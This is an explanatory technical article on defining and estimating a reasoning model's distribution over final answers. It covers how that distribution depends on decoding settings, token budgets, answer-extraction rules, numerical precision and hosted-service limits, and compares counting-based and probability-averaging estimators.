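# The final-answer distribution as the output of a reasoning model

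## From next-token probabilities to a distribution over answers

A reasoning model is a language model that generates intermediate text, its reasoning chain, before it gives a final answer. If the same model runs twice on the same question, the chains will usually differ, and sometimes the answers will too. The answer distribution gives the total probability of each final answer, summed over all the chains that lead to it. It is one of three things that could be considered a reasoning model's output. The others are the next-token distribution, which is the model's set of probabilities for the next small piece of text, and the single transcript (one chain together with its answer) that a user reads. The three tend to agree on easy questions, but when they disagree, the same model can be right judged by one of them and wrong judged by another.

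### Tokens, decoding and chains

Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one or a punctuation mark. Given any text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. Everything else about the model's behaviour comes from applying this next-token distribution over and over. To get the probability of a whole completion y, given a question x, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens along the way:

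p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The last factor belongs to a special end-of-text token, so the length of the completion is random as well.

A decoding rule turns the model's probabilities into text by picking one token at each step and appending it. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so in principle it gives the same transcript every time. Sampling draws the token at random in proportion to its probability. Temperature controls how random the draw is by dividing the model's raw token scores before they are converted into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, lower values shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and as the temperature approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

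The next step is to split the transcript into the chain, z, and the answer, a. Recent reasoning models emit a marker when the chain ends, and Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) split the transcript there in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*. They call the split a parsing convention, which is fair because the model assigns probabilities to the full string whether or not anyone splits it. Older models had no such marker. For arithmetic questions in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted the model to finish with "The answer is" and took the first number after those words.

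### The sum over chains

With the cut in place, the probability of a transcript splits into two factors: the probability of the chain, and the probability of the answer once that chain is on the page. The answer distribution adds up their product over all chains:

m(a | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(a | x, z)

The probability of answer a is a sum over all possible chains, where each chain z contributes the probability that the model writes it times the probability that the model then answers a. Statisticians call this marginalising over z, a latent variable, meaning a quantity that the process passes through but the final result leaves out. *Latent Veracity Inference*, discussed below, reads the same sum as an average of the probability of a given each chain, over chains sampled from the model.

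The second factor is often trivial. In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) focus on the case where it is always 0 or 1, on the grounds that a good chain "should leave no ambiguity about the correct answer". In that case, m(a | x) is the total probability of the chains that end in a.

It is easy to confuse m with the direct-answer distribution, which the model gives when it has to answer without a chain, because both can be described as "the probability of the answer given the question". The direct-answer distribution takes much less compute to obtain. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) therefore use separate symbols for the two. Neither distribution determines the other, and they probably differ on the very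 questions for which people use reasoning models. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) recommends this kind of latent-variable model when the answer is hard to model directly but the chain, and the answer given the chain, are each easier to model.

Nobody can compute the sum exactly for a real model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4699 different strings of 1,000 tokens, and Zhou and colleagues point out that a single chain may contain thousands of tokens. Nearly all of those strings are gibberish with negligible probability, but leaving them out doesn't help much, because each sensible chain is improbable too. Even if the model gives every token of a 1,000-token chain a probability of 0.9, the whole chain has a probability below 1 in 10^45, and a billion such chains would cover practically none of the total. Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022) wrote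 down the same sum for chain-of-thought prompting in *Language Model Cascades* and noted that it cannot be computed in practice.

Running the model to sample a transcript, then discarding the chain and keeping the answer, gives an exact draw from m. Approximation is needed only to infer the whole distribution from a limited number of draws.

### A toy question with three chains

To illustrate the disagreement between the levels, suppose a model can write only three chains for some question. The first token determines the chain, and every later token, including the answer, has probability 1. Sampling is at temperature 1.

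| Chain | Probability of its first token | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | A |
| 2 | 0.3 | B |
| 3 | 0.3 | B |

Greedy decoding picks the first token of chain 1, because 0.4 beats 0.3, and gives A on every run.

The next-token distribution depends on the position in the transcript. Before the first token, it covers three possible openings and no answers. Right after chain 1 it gives A probability 1, and right after chain 2 or chain 3 it gives B probability 1. The final answer therefore has next-token probability 1 in every transcript this model can produce, even though half of the possible answers are wrong. This is the probability of the answer given the chain, and it doesn't measure how likely the model was to write that chain.

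In the answer distribution, A has probability 0.4 and B has probability 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The most probable answer, called the modal answer, is B, and its margin over A is 0.2.

All of this describes one fixed model. If the correct answer is B, the greedy transcript is wrong every time, a single sampled transcript is right six times in ten, and the modal answer is right. If the correct answer is A, the greedy transcript is right every time and the modal answer is wrong. The answer distribution is therefore no guide to the truth by itself, because the model's chains may well tend to end in a wrong answer.

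Greedy decoding looks only one token ahead and can miss the most probable transcript, but here it finds it. That transcript is chain 1 followed by A, with probability 0.4, and a perfect search over transcripts would return it too. B is more probable than A only when the probabilities of chains 2 and 3 are added together. In 2022, according to Dohan and colleagues, the most common approach was to search for the single most probable chain and use it in place of the whole sum. On the toy question, that approach returns A.

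The table also does not constrain the direct-answer distribution. If this model had to answer immediately, it might give A a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, and either would be consistent with the three chains.

### Where the latent-variable view comes from

Machine translation had the same problem well before chain-of-thought prompting. Many systems of the 2000s built a translation by applying a sequence of rules, called a derivation, and many different derivations could produce the same sentence. Blunsom, Cohn and Osborne (2008), in *A Discriminative Latent Variable Model for Statistical Machine Translation*, found that fifteen-word sentences in their training data had on average more than 70 million derivations of the reference translation. Li, Eisner and Khudanpur (2009), in *Variational Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, called derivations "nuisance variables" because the system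 needs them but the user only wants the sentence. Most systems nevertheless scored a translation by its single best derivation.

Blunsom and colleagues give an example that works like the toy question. Their system's best derivation translated the French "carte sur la table" as "on the table card", because one high-scoring rule moved the word for "card" to the end. When they added up the probabilities of each translation's derivations, "card on the table" had the highest total, because many weaker rules that kept the French word order together outweighed the one strong rule. On their development set, choosing the best translation instead of the best derivation raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human reference translations) from 28.71 to 31.23.

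That gain came from a model trained on all derivations. The same change added only about 0.6 points for a model trained on one derivation per sentence, and it slightly hurt systems trained in the standard way of the time. So summing over hidden paths does not always help, but it seems to when the probabilities can be meaningfully added together.

Finding the best translation was also intractable for the translation researchers, but Li and colleagues note that they could compute the total over all derivations of any given sentence, because derivations share parts and a compact graph can store them all. Reasoning chains generally don't allow a comparable saving. The next-token distribution depends on all the text so far, so two chains that differ in an early word remain separate to the end.

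In 2020, *Towards Interpretable Natural Language Understanding with Explanations as Latent Variables* treated a natural-language explanation as the hidden step between a sentence and its label. In March 2022, two groups applied the idea to chains of thought. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, in *STaR*, described a language model as a "discrete latent variable model" and used the sum over chains to motivate fine-tuning the model on chains that reached the correct answer. Wang and colleagues applied the idea to decoding. Their "sample-and-marginalize" procedure samples a number of chains, ignores their contents and returns the most frequent final answer. This method, known as self-consistency or majority voting, beat greedy decoding on most of the benchmarks they tried. Phan and colleagues later stated explicitly that self-consistency is a sampling method for finding the most probable answer under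 m.

Arzhantsev and colleagues made the most direct case for the answer distribution in May 2026. They argued that methods which favour probable transcripts have the wrong target, because two derivations of the same answer compete with each other when they should count as joint support for it. In the toy question, chains 2 and 3 reach the same answer, but each loses to chain 1 separately. Arzhantsev and colleagues instead propose marginal sharpening, which favours answers with a high total probability.

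The argument is convincing when only the answer will be used. It is weaker when the chain matters too, for instance because a student or an auditor will read it. A model can reach a correct answer for an erroneous reason, as Dohan and colleagues observe, and m adds up the probabilities of sound and unsound chains alike. Long answers such as programs raise another difficulty. Arzhantsev and colleagues define m over answer strings, so two programs that differ only in a variable name are formally two answers, each with its own probability. Pooling them requires an answer rule, a procedure that extracts the answer and decides which answers count as the same.

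In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) use such a rule, a fixed parser that maps each piece of answer text to one label. They argue that final accuracy ignores the path to the answer, so they also estimate the answer distribution at successive points along a chain by sampling many continuations from each point. They do this for sixteen open-weight models. On the toy question, the probability of A would start at 0.4 and jump to 1 as soon as the first token of chain 1 appeared. The answer distribution and the certainty at the end of a transcript are thus the same kind of quantity, measured before and after the chain.

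### Scores and equivalence

The choice of level affects what an evaluation score describes. Suppose every question on a benchmark behaves like the toy question, and B is always correct. Greedy decoding would score 0%, sampling one transcript per question would score about 60%, and taking a majority vote over many samples would score nearly 100%. All three results are correct, and evaluators would probably report each of them as "accuracy".

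It matters just as much when people call two systems equivalent, such as a model and a compressed version of it. A second model that writes chain 1 with probability 0.4 and chain 2 with probability 0.6 has the same answer distribution as the first, but greedy decoding now gives B. A third model that always writes chain 1 matches the first model's greedy transcript token for token, but it never answers B, which the first model does more than half the time. A test that compares only greedy outputs would reject the second model as a replacement for the first and accept the third.

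## Settings to fix before an answer distribution is defined

The sum over chains, as written so far, contains only a model and a question, and that is too little to give a number. Some program has to turn token probabilities into text, stop at some point and extract an answer, and each of these steps affects the result. A fuller definition is

m(a | x) = Σ p_s(y | x), summed over all transcripts y with r(y) = a

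p_s(y | x) is the probability of producing transcript y given question x under decoding settings s, and r is the answer rule, which maps each transcript to an answer or to "no answer". Two people who use the same weights and question but different s or r are estimating different distributions, and drawing more samples won't remove the difference.

The input x also needs care, because it is the exact text the model receives, including any template and worked examples. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, put the same five worked examples in five different orders before 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Across these orders, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%.

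### Temperature and truncation

At temperature T, the sampler raises every token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In the toy question from the previous section, the first token determines the rest of the chain, so the effect of temperature on the answers is easy to calculate. Chain 1 ends in A, and chains 2 and 3 end in B.

| Temperature | Power | Weights of chains 1, 2, 3 | A | B | Modal answer |
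|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | B |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.16, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.53 | B |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.0256, 0.0081, 0.0081 | 0.61 | 0.39 | A |

At temperature 0.5, A has probability 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09) = 0.47. The modal answer changes at a temperature of about 0.42.

Lowering the temperature is therefore not a way to get closer to the modal answer. The sampler applies the power to each chain separately, so chains 2 and 3 each lose probability relative to chain 1, even though their combined probability was higher at the start. Marginal sharpening, the method of Arzhantsev and colleagues, instead applies the power to each answer's total probability. A power of 2 would then raise the probability of B from 0.60 to 0.36 / (0.16 + 0.36) = 0.69. In a real model, the temperature acts at every token of a long chain, and no simple formula gives its effect on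 the answer distribution.

Truncation removes unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With k = 2, the toy model loses one of its two equally likely B chains, and the probability of A rises to 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.57. A top-p value of 0.95 keeps all three chains.

Studies of small open-weight reasoning models don't share a convention for sampling settings. Arzhantsev and colleagues sampled at temperature 1. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.95, and *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95 and top-k 20. All of these are sensible choices, but nobody can check a claim that a model answers B "60% of the time" if the temperature is missing,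 because the claim may be true at one temperature and false at another.

### Token budget

Every run has a limit on how many tokens the model may generate, and reasoning models often reach it. Arzhantsev and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, with three different limits. Single-sample accuracy was 0.292 at 2,048 tokens, 0.451 at 4,096 and 0.709 at 8,192. The larger Qwen3-8B scored 0.285, 0.623 and 0.845 at the same limits. The two models look about equally accurate at the smallest limit but are 17 points apart at 4,096 tokens.

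Beyond some point, raising the token limit barely changes the answers. Verma varied the limit for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level word problems, with greedy decoding. At 256 tokens, 59.2% of the responses hit the limit and accuracy was 51.55%. At 1,024 tokens, only 0.2% hit the limit and accuracy was about 93%. Raising the limit to 4,096 changed seven answers, and the average response grew from 290 tokens to 293. These responses were short, though. In a separate run with the model's thinking mode on and a limit of 256 tokens, every response was cut off before the answer began. Harder problems also need far more tokens than GSM8K, as the MATH-500 figures show, so a limit that is ample for one benchmark may be too low for another.

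When the token limit cuts chains off, we have to decide how to count the unfinished ones. Suppose we sample at temperature 1 with a limit of 2,048 tokens, and that in the toy question chain 1 takes 1,500 tokens and chains 2 and 3 take 3,000 each.

| Treatment of unfinished chains | A | B | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as a separate outcome | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Drop and rescale | 1 | 0 | none |
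| Force an answer | 0.4 or more | 0.6 or less | 0 |

With a limit of 4,096 tokens, B would have had probability 0.6. Dropping the unfinished chains makes the model look certain of A because the chain leading to A is short. Dropping them will also distort real distributions whenever chain length is related to the answer. This seems likely, since a model that finds a mistake in its work has to write more.

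Forcing an answer means cutting the chain off and making the model answer from what it has written so far. This gives a distribution over answers given partial chains, and an ordinary run with the same budget would never have produced those answers. The distribution can be useful, for instance to learn how much a model knows halfway through. *Concise-9B* (2026), a study of shortening a model's reasoning, applies the same checker to forced and natural answers, which at least keeps the answer rule constant. Readers still need to know how many answers were forced.

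Often nobody makes this decision deliberately, so it depends on how the extraction software works. Jo and colleagues set a limit of 4,096 tokens on MMLU, and between 2.8% and 6.8% of their five models' outputs ended before the reasoning was complete, mostly because the model had started repeating itself. For each model they then applied the extraction rule that worked best overall. For Qwen3-14B, that rule searched for phrases such as "X is the answer" and found nothing in 43.6% of the unfinished outputs. For Qwen3-8B, it took the last standalone capital letter in the text and found nothing in only 4.4% of them. More than half of the unfinished Qwen3-8B outputs were therefore counted as wrong answers, although the model had not given an answer. Verma's cut-off thinking run still scored 8.4%, presumably because the extractor picked up numbers from the middle of the reasoning.

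Counting "no answer" as a separate outcome is probably the best default, because anyone can still compute the rescaled version by dividing the other probabilities by 1 minus the probability of no answer. The original distribution can't be recovered from the rescaled one if the record omits the unfinished chains.

### The answer rule

Extraction alone can cause large errors. Verma stored one set of Qwen3-8B outputs on GSM8K and scored it three times. Accuracy was 90.37% when taking the last number and 87.87% when taking the number after a required marker. A looser rule that searched for phrases such as "answer is", or for a closing equals sign, gave 54.59%, because it often picked up intermediate arithmetic. Jo and colleagues found that changing the extraction rule also changed the distribution of extracted letters on MMLU and the ranking of their models.

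Most extraction problems go away when the model marks its answer clearly. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared rule-based extraction with a separate judge on tens of thousands of runs. Where the response contained a boxed answer or consisted only of the answer, the two methods disagreed in 20 of 44,982 runs. The other 463 disagreements came from rules that searched for an answer-like phrase or read the final line. Those rules were used for 46% of responses with reasoning switched on and 26% with it off, so extraction is a bigger problem for reasoning models than for others.

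A good extraction rule also covers cases where the model ignores the requested format. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) gives a full rule for two mathematics benchmarks. It takes the first number inside the last box or, if there is no box, the last number in the final 160 characters. Under this rule, "336" matches a reference answer of "336°". The rule would also extract 3 from a box containing 3/4, which is harmless on benchmarks with whole-number answers but would be a serious bug on others.

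Deciding which answers are the same can change the modal answer even when extraction is perfect. Suppose a model's answers to some question have these probabilities as strings:

| Answer string | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 1/2 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |

The modal answer is 2 if every distinct string counts as its own answer, but if 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same number, that number has probability 0.60 and becomes the modal answer. *Concise-9B* combines equivalent answers in this way, treating 0.5 as the same answer as 1/2, and "B" as the same answer as "(B)" or the text of option B. This is clearly right for most purposes, but if the question requires a fraction in lowest terms, 0.5 is arguably a different and incorrect answer.

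It is harder to decide whether two answers are the same when the answers are programs. Arzhantsev and colleagues compared the outputs of two versions of their decoder on 62 programming problems where both had produced usable Python code. The programs were identical in 41 cases and differed only in variable names or imports in 15. In the other 6, a manual review found the same logic written in another way. Comparing the programs as strings would therefore give 21 disagreements, while comparing what they do would probably give none. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs compute the same function, so in practice people run both on test inputs and compare the outputs. The choice of test inputs then becomes part of the answer rule, because programs that agree on some inputs may differ on others.

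For proofs and prose, a human or model judge usually compares answers for meaning, which adds the judge's errors to the measurement. The judge may also match answer 1 with answer 2 and answer 2 with answer 3, but not answer 1 with answer 3. The answers then don't fall into groups, so the answer distribution is undefined until someone chooses how to resolve the conflict.

Jo and colleagues propose avoiding extraction rules by calling the model a second time. They give it the question, its earlier output and the prefix "Answer:", with reasoning switched off, and use what it writes next. This beat the best extraction rule for each of their five models by 1.2 to 5.0 points, and it agreed better with human readers in a sample of 300 disputed cases. However, they acknowledge that the regenerated answer sometimes differs from the one the model explicitly wrote. The second call adds a random step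 with its own settings, so anyone who uses it should describe it as part of the system under study.

### Hardware and numerical precision

Yuan and colleagues tested whether greedy decoding is as repeatable in practice as it is in principle. They ran four models, two of them reasoning models, on five mathematics and programming benchmarks. They repeated each greedy run under 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together) of 8, 16 and 32, and measured how much accuracy varied across them.

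The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points on AIME'24 in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. That is nearly three of the benchmark's 30 problems. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. In FP32, a 32-bit format, it fell to 0 on AIME'24 and 0.12 points on MATH-500. The two models without reasoning varied by less than 2 points on AIME'24 even in BF16.

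The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited digits, so (a + b) + c can come out slightly different from a + (b + c). GPUs add long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware and the batch size. BF16 keeps 7 bits for the fractional part of a number and FP32 keeps 23, so rounding errors are much larger in BF16.

These errors usually don't matter, because the most probable token leads by a wide margin, but they can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which two greedy runs on the same question diverged. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Under greedy decoding, that small shift changes the chosen word, and everything after it can differ. Reasoning models write long chains with many near-ties, so their runs have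 many chances to diverge. In BF16, over 90% of the 7B model's MATH-500 responses diverged somewhere across the 12 configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

The answer distribution should be less sensitive to numerical precision than the greedy transcript is. If two tokens are nearly tied, sampling picks each about half the time, and a small change in their probabilities changes those frequencies only a little. Yuan and colleagues still argue that precision is a serious problem for sampling too. They measured average accuracy over repeated samples in six configurations. With 64 samples per problem on AIME'24, the standard deviation across configurations in BF16 was between 0.18 and 0.88 points.

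This evidence is weaker than it looks. With 64 samples on each of 30 problems, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 1.1 points. One of the non-reasoning models had a deviation of exactly 0 in FP32, which suggests that the configurations shared their random seeds. If so, rounding errors in BF16 would have replaced some samples with new draws, and the averages would vary even if the underlying distribution had not changed. Yuan and colleagues also report one reversal, in which the 7B reasoning model varied more in FP32 (0.74) than in BF16 (0.37), and they attribute it to the small dataset. Precision therefore matters a great deal for anyone who reports a single greedy run, but whether it shifts the answer distribution is still open.

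Switching the inference engine, the software that runs the model, can have a larger effect. Verma cites a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues in which the GSM8K accuracy of one reasoning model varied by 16.6 points across five engines, with the weights, prompts, decoding settings, precision and hardware held constant. Part of the variation came from engine defaults that a user could correct, and part came from numerical differences.

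According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab showed in September 2025 that most of the numerical variation at temperature 0 comes from changes in batch size, because a server groups whatever requests have arrived. The company wrote replacement GPU routines that always add numbers in the same order, and got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, with an overhead of about 61.5%. SGLang's developers later reduced the overhead to about 34% in their open-source engine.

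Several groups have since looked for faster methods. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that under the fixed-order approach, a single request that needs determinism can cut a server's throughput by 56%. Its own system produces a result quickly, then checks it and redoes it where necessary. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the ordinary routines but controls the shape of each batch, and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than fixed-order inference. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape of the batch, but does not guarantee determinism when the batch size changes.

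An inference engine's "deterministic" mode does not always guarantee identical token scores. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, call a system deterministic if the same model, deployment configuration, prompt and sampler state always give bit-for-bit identical token scores. They tested the deterministic modes of two widely used engines, SGLang and vLLM. On Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, both engines' modes failed some comparisons in every category, including changes of batch and reuse of stored computations. Qin and colleagues' own engine, Vosti, passed all 5,488 of its comparisons across seven models.

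Determinism of this kind makes a run repeatable but doesn't make the output correct, as Qin and colleagues point out, and two deterministic servers with different hardware may still give different outputs. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) object to deterministic inference altogether because it hides a model's uncertainty. Their objection holds against judging a model by one greedy output, but not against determinism in Qin and colleagues' sense, where the sampler state is one of the inputs, so a new random seed gives a new draw and the full distribution stays available. Their distinction between bitwise determinism and distributional reproducibility is more useful. Distributional reproducibility requires only that outcome frequencies stay stable across seeds, hardware and batching. This is all an answer distribution needs, though bitwise determinism makes errors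 much easier to trace.

### What a hosted service lets a caller fix

Someone who runs an open-weight model can set everything discussed so far. Hosted services limit which settings their customers can change, and the limits vary by provider and even by model.

Callers often cannot set the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, notes that Claude Sonnet 5 no longer accepts temperature, top-p or top-k, and that OpenRouter ignores these settings without warning the caller. OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling parameters, according to a user's table in the forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, although GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is "none". If the table is right, callers can set GPT-5.2's temperature only by turning off its reasoning. Google lets callers set the temperature for Gemini 3 Pro but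 strongly recommends leaving it at 1.0 (*New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*).

Callers usually set an effort level rather than an exact amount of reasoning. OpenAI's API reference lists seven values, including "none", "minimal" and "low". *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, describes effort as soft guidance and the maximum token count as a strict limit that covers both the chain and the answer. Two requests at "high" effort may therefore use very different amounts of reasoning, and a low token limit can still cut either one off.

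Defaults also differ between models. If a request doesn't mention thinking, Claude Opus 4.8 answers without a separate reasoning chain, while Claude Opus 5.5 has thinking on, and no setting turns it off. A researcher who changes only the model name in a script could therefore compare a distribution of direct answers with one of reasoned answers. The direct-answer distribution isn't available for Opus 5.5. The newer models also determine when to think, so some samples for an easy question may include a reasoning chain while others don't.

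Anthropic never returns the raw chain. It offers a summary written by a different model, which many Claude models leave out by default. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, with only the final output returned by default and summaries available on request. Google applies its thinking levels and budgets to the raw thoughts, not to the summaries. Hiding the chain matters little for estimating an answer distribution, since the chain is discarded anyway, but it prevents checking whether an odd answer came from a chain that went wrong or from a bad extraction.

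A service could also draw several chains for each request and return the most common answer. In the toy question, a hidden vote over five samples would raise the frequency of B from 0.60 to 0.68, and a caller who sees only final answers could not distinguish this from a model that gives B with probability 0.68 in a single run. Measurements on a hosted service therefore describe the service rather than the model alone. They also apply to a particular time because, as Joshi and colleagues note, a provider may replace the model behind a name without notice.

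### What a claim must state

- The exact model version and the full prompt, including any template and worked examples.
- The temperature and any truncation, or a note that the service doesn't allow the caller to set them.
- The token budget, the share of runs that reached it, and whether those runs count as "no answer", drop out or have to conclude.
- The complete answer rule: how it finds an answer, what it does when the format is wrong, and which answers it treats as the same.
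- The inference engine and its version, the number format, the hardware and the batch size. These matter most when the claim rests on greedy decoding.
- For a hosted service, the provider, the dates of the requests, the effort level and the thinking mode.

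## Estimating the distribution from samples

Anyone who can run a model can estimate its answer distribution by counting. They run the question n times, apply the answer rule to each transcript, and report the share of runs that ended in each answer. Some procedures also use the model's probabilities. A few of these improve on counting, while others estimate a different quantity that is easy to mistake for the answer distribution.

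### Counting answers

The share of runs that end in answer a is an unbiased estimate of m(a | x), meaning it's correct on average over many repetitions. For n independent runs, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p = m(a | x). With p = 0.5 and n = 64, this is 0.0625, and a rough 95% interval around an estimate of 0.5 goes from 0.38 to 0.62. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

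More runs bring the estimate closer to the model's distribution, which may itself be far from the truth. In *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025) compare the estimated probability of an answer with 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the model gives the answer with probability p, the expected squared difference after n runs is the sum of an estimation error, p(1 − p)/n, and a model error, the squared distance from p to 1 or 0. In the toy question, B has probability 0.6. If B is correct, 64 runs give an estimation error of about 0.004 and a model error of 0.16, and more runs reduce only the estimation error.

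The standard error formula fails for answers that never appear in the sample, because it gives them an error of zero, as though they were impossible. If an answer is absent from 100 runs, a better approach is to find the largest probability p for which 100 misses in a row would still happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^100 = 0.05 gives p = 0.0295, so the 95% upper bound is about 3%. For n runs the bound is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs.

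This bound applies only to a single answer named in advance, and the total probability of all unseen answers can be much larger. A model that gave a million answers equal probability would probably produce 100 different answers in 100 runs, and the unseen answers would still have 99.99% of the probability. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard tool in statistics, estimates the total probability of unseen answers as the share of runs whose answer appeared exactly once.

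Counting is also biased when the same counts determine which answer to report. If two answers each have probability 0.5, whichever leads after 64 runs will have an average frequency of about 0.55. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (2025) bounds the resulting error for questions with two possible answers, when a researcher averages over m questions with n calls each. The part of the squared error that comes from the limited number of calls is at most 1/(2πn) + 1/(4nm). The first term doesn't contain m, so a larger benchmark won't remove the bias. A simple fix is to choose the modal answer with one batch of runs and estimate its probability with another.

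All of this assumes independent runs. If any two of the n runs have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes 64 runs worth only about 39 independent ones. Runs could be correlated on a hosted service that sometimes returns a stored response.

### Averaging the model's own probabilities

Someone with access to the token probabilities can stop each run at the end of the chain, read off p(a | x, z), and average it over the sampled chains. This average is also an unbiased estimate of m(a | x), because m(a | x) is defined as the expected value of p(a | x, z) over the chains the model generates.

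It never has more variance than counting with the same number of chains. The variance of a single count splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = [variance of p(a | x, z) across chains] + [average of p(a | x, z) · (1 − p(a | x, z))]

The first part comes from drawing the chain and the second from drawing an answer after it. Averaging the probabilities skips the second draw, so it removes the second part. Statisticians call this Rao–Blackwellisation. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, prove a version of it for the gradients they use to train a model. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) restates that their result requires the correct answer to be a unique string and the check to be an exact match.

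The size of the gain depends on how much the chain leaves open. Suppose half of a model's chains give answer a one probability and the other half give it another, and that the overall probability is 0.5. With 64 chains:

| p(a \| x, z) in each half | Standard error, counting | Standard error, averaging | Runs that counting needs to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.0625 | 0.0125 | 1,600 |
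| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.0625 | 0.0500 | 100 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.0625 | 0.0613 | 67 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 64 |

In the last row, which is the case that Phan and colleagues assume, the two methods coincide.

Recent reasoning models seem to be near the bottom of this table. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, replayed completed chains from open-weight models on multiple-choice questions and took the option with the highest probability. This option matched the model's original answer in 98.3% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. If chains typically left the top option with a probability of 0.9, a sampled answer would differ from it about one time in ten, unless a low temperature or truncation suppressed the other options. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) also found that, on tasks with a fixed set of answers, chain-of-thought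 prompting concentrates the token probabilities.

A reasoning chain does not always settle the final answer. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) tests whether uncertainty at the answer token helps identify wrong answers when vision-language models answer yes/no questions about the objects in an image. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking it did not help, with a score of 0.492 where 0.5 is chance, because the chain had already settled the answer by its end. For GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking the score was 0.716, so that model's chains leave some uncertainty about the answer.

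Averaging has a clearer advantage for rare answers. If every chain gives some answer a probability of 0.001, that answer will usually not appear in 100 runs, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.001 from the first run. We should be careful about interpreting such small values, though. According to *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the chain largely fixes the top choice, but the relative probabilities of the other options stay close to what the model would have given them without the chain. Top-p sampling at 0.95 would also set an option with probability 0.001 to zero after a chain that had settled on another answer.

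In practice, errors can creep in where the chain meets the answer:

- The probabilities must reflect the decoding settings. If the sampler uses temperature 0.7, the probability of the answer needs the same temperature.
- One answer can have several spellings. Carlon and colleagues add up the probabilities of every single-token spelling of an option letter, and also report how much probability falls on valid options at all.
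- The split between chain and answer must fall between tokens. In the template of *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, the bracket that closes the answer tag could merge with whatever follows it, so Zhou, Liu and colleagues end the chain just before that bracket.

When there are too many correct strings to list, their total probability has to be estimated. One way is to pick a correct string at random and multiply its probability by the number of correct strings, but this can have much higher variance than sampling an answer and checking it. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* proves that, for a fixed chain and N correct strings with total probability P, the worst-case variance is (N − 1)P² for the random string and P(1 − P) for the sampled answer. For ten strings and P = 0.5, these are 2.25 and 0.25. The paper's training method therefore samples several answers after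 each chain and counts the correct ones.

Another mistake is to average log-probabilities and then convert back. If half the chains give a probability of 0.9 and half give 0.1, the true average is 0.5, but this method gives 0.3. The result is never higher than the true average, and some training methods deliberately use it as a lower bound.

### Answering without a chain

If the model is made to answer immediately, the probability of each option can be read off directly. This takes a single pass and has no sampling error, but it gives the direct-answer distribution rather than the final-answer distribution. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* uses the term "non-thinking probability" for the direct-answer probability because it "does not marginalize over possible thinking traces".

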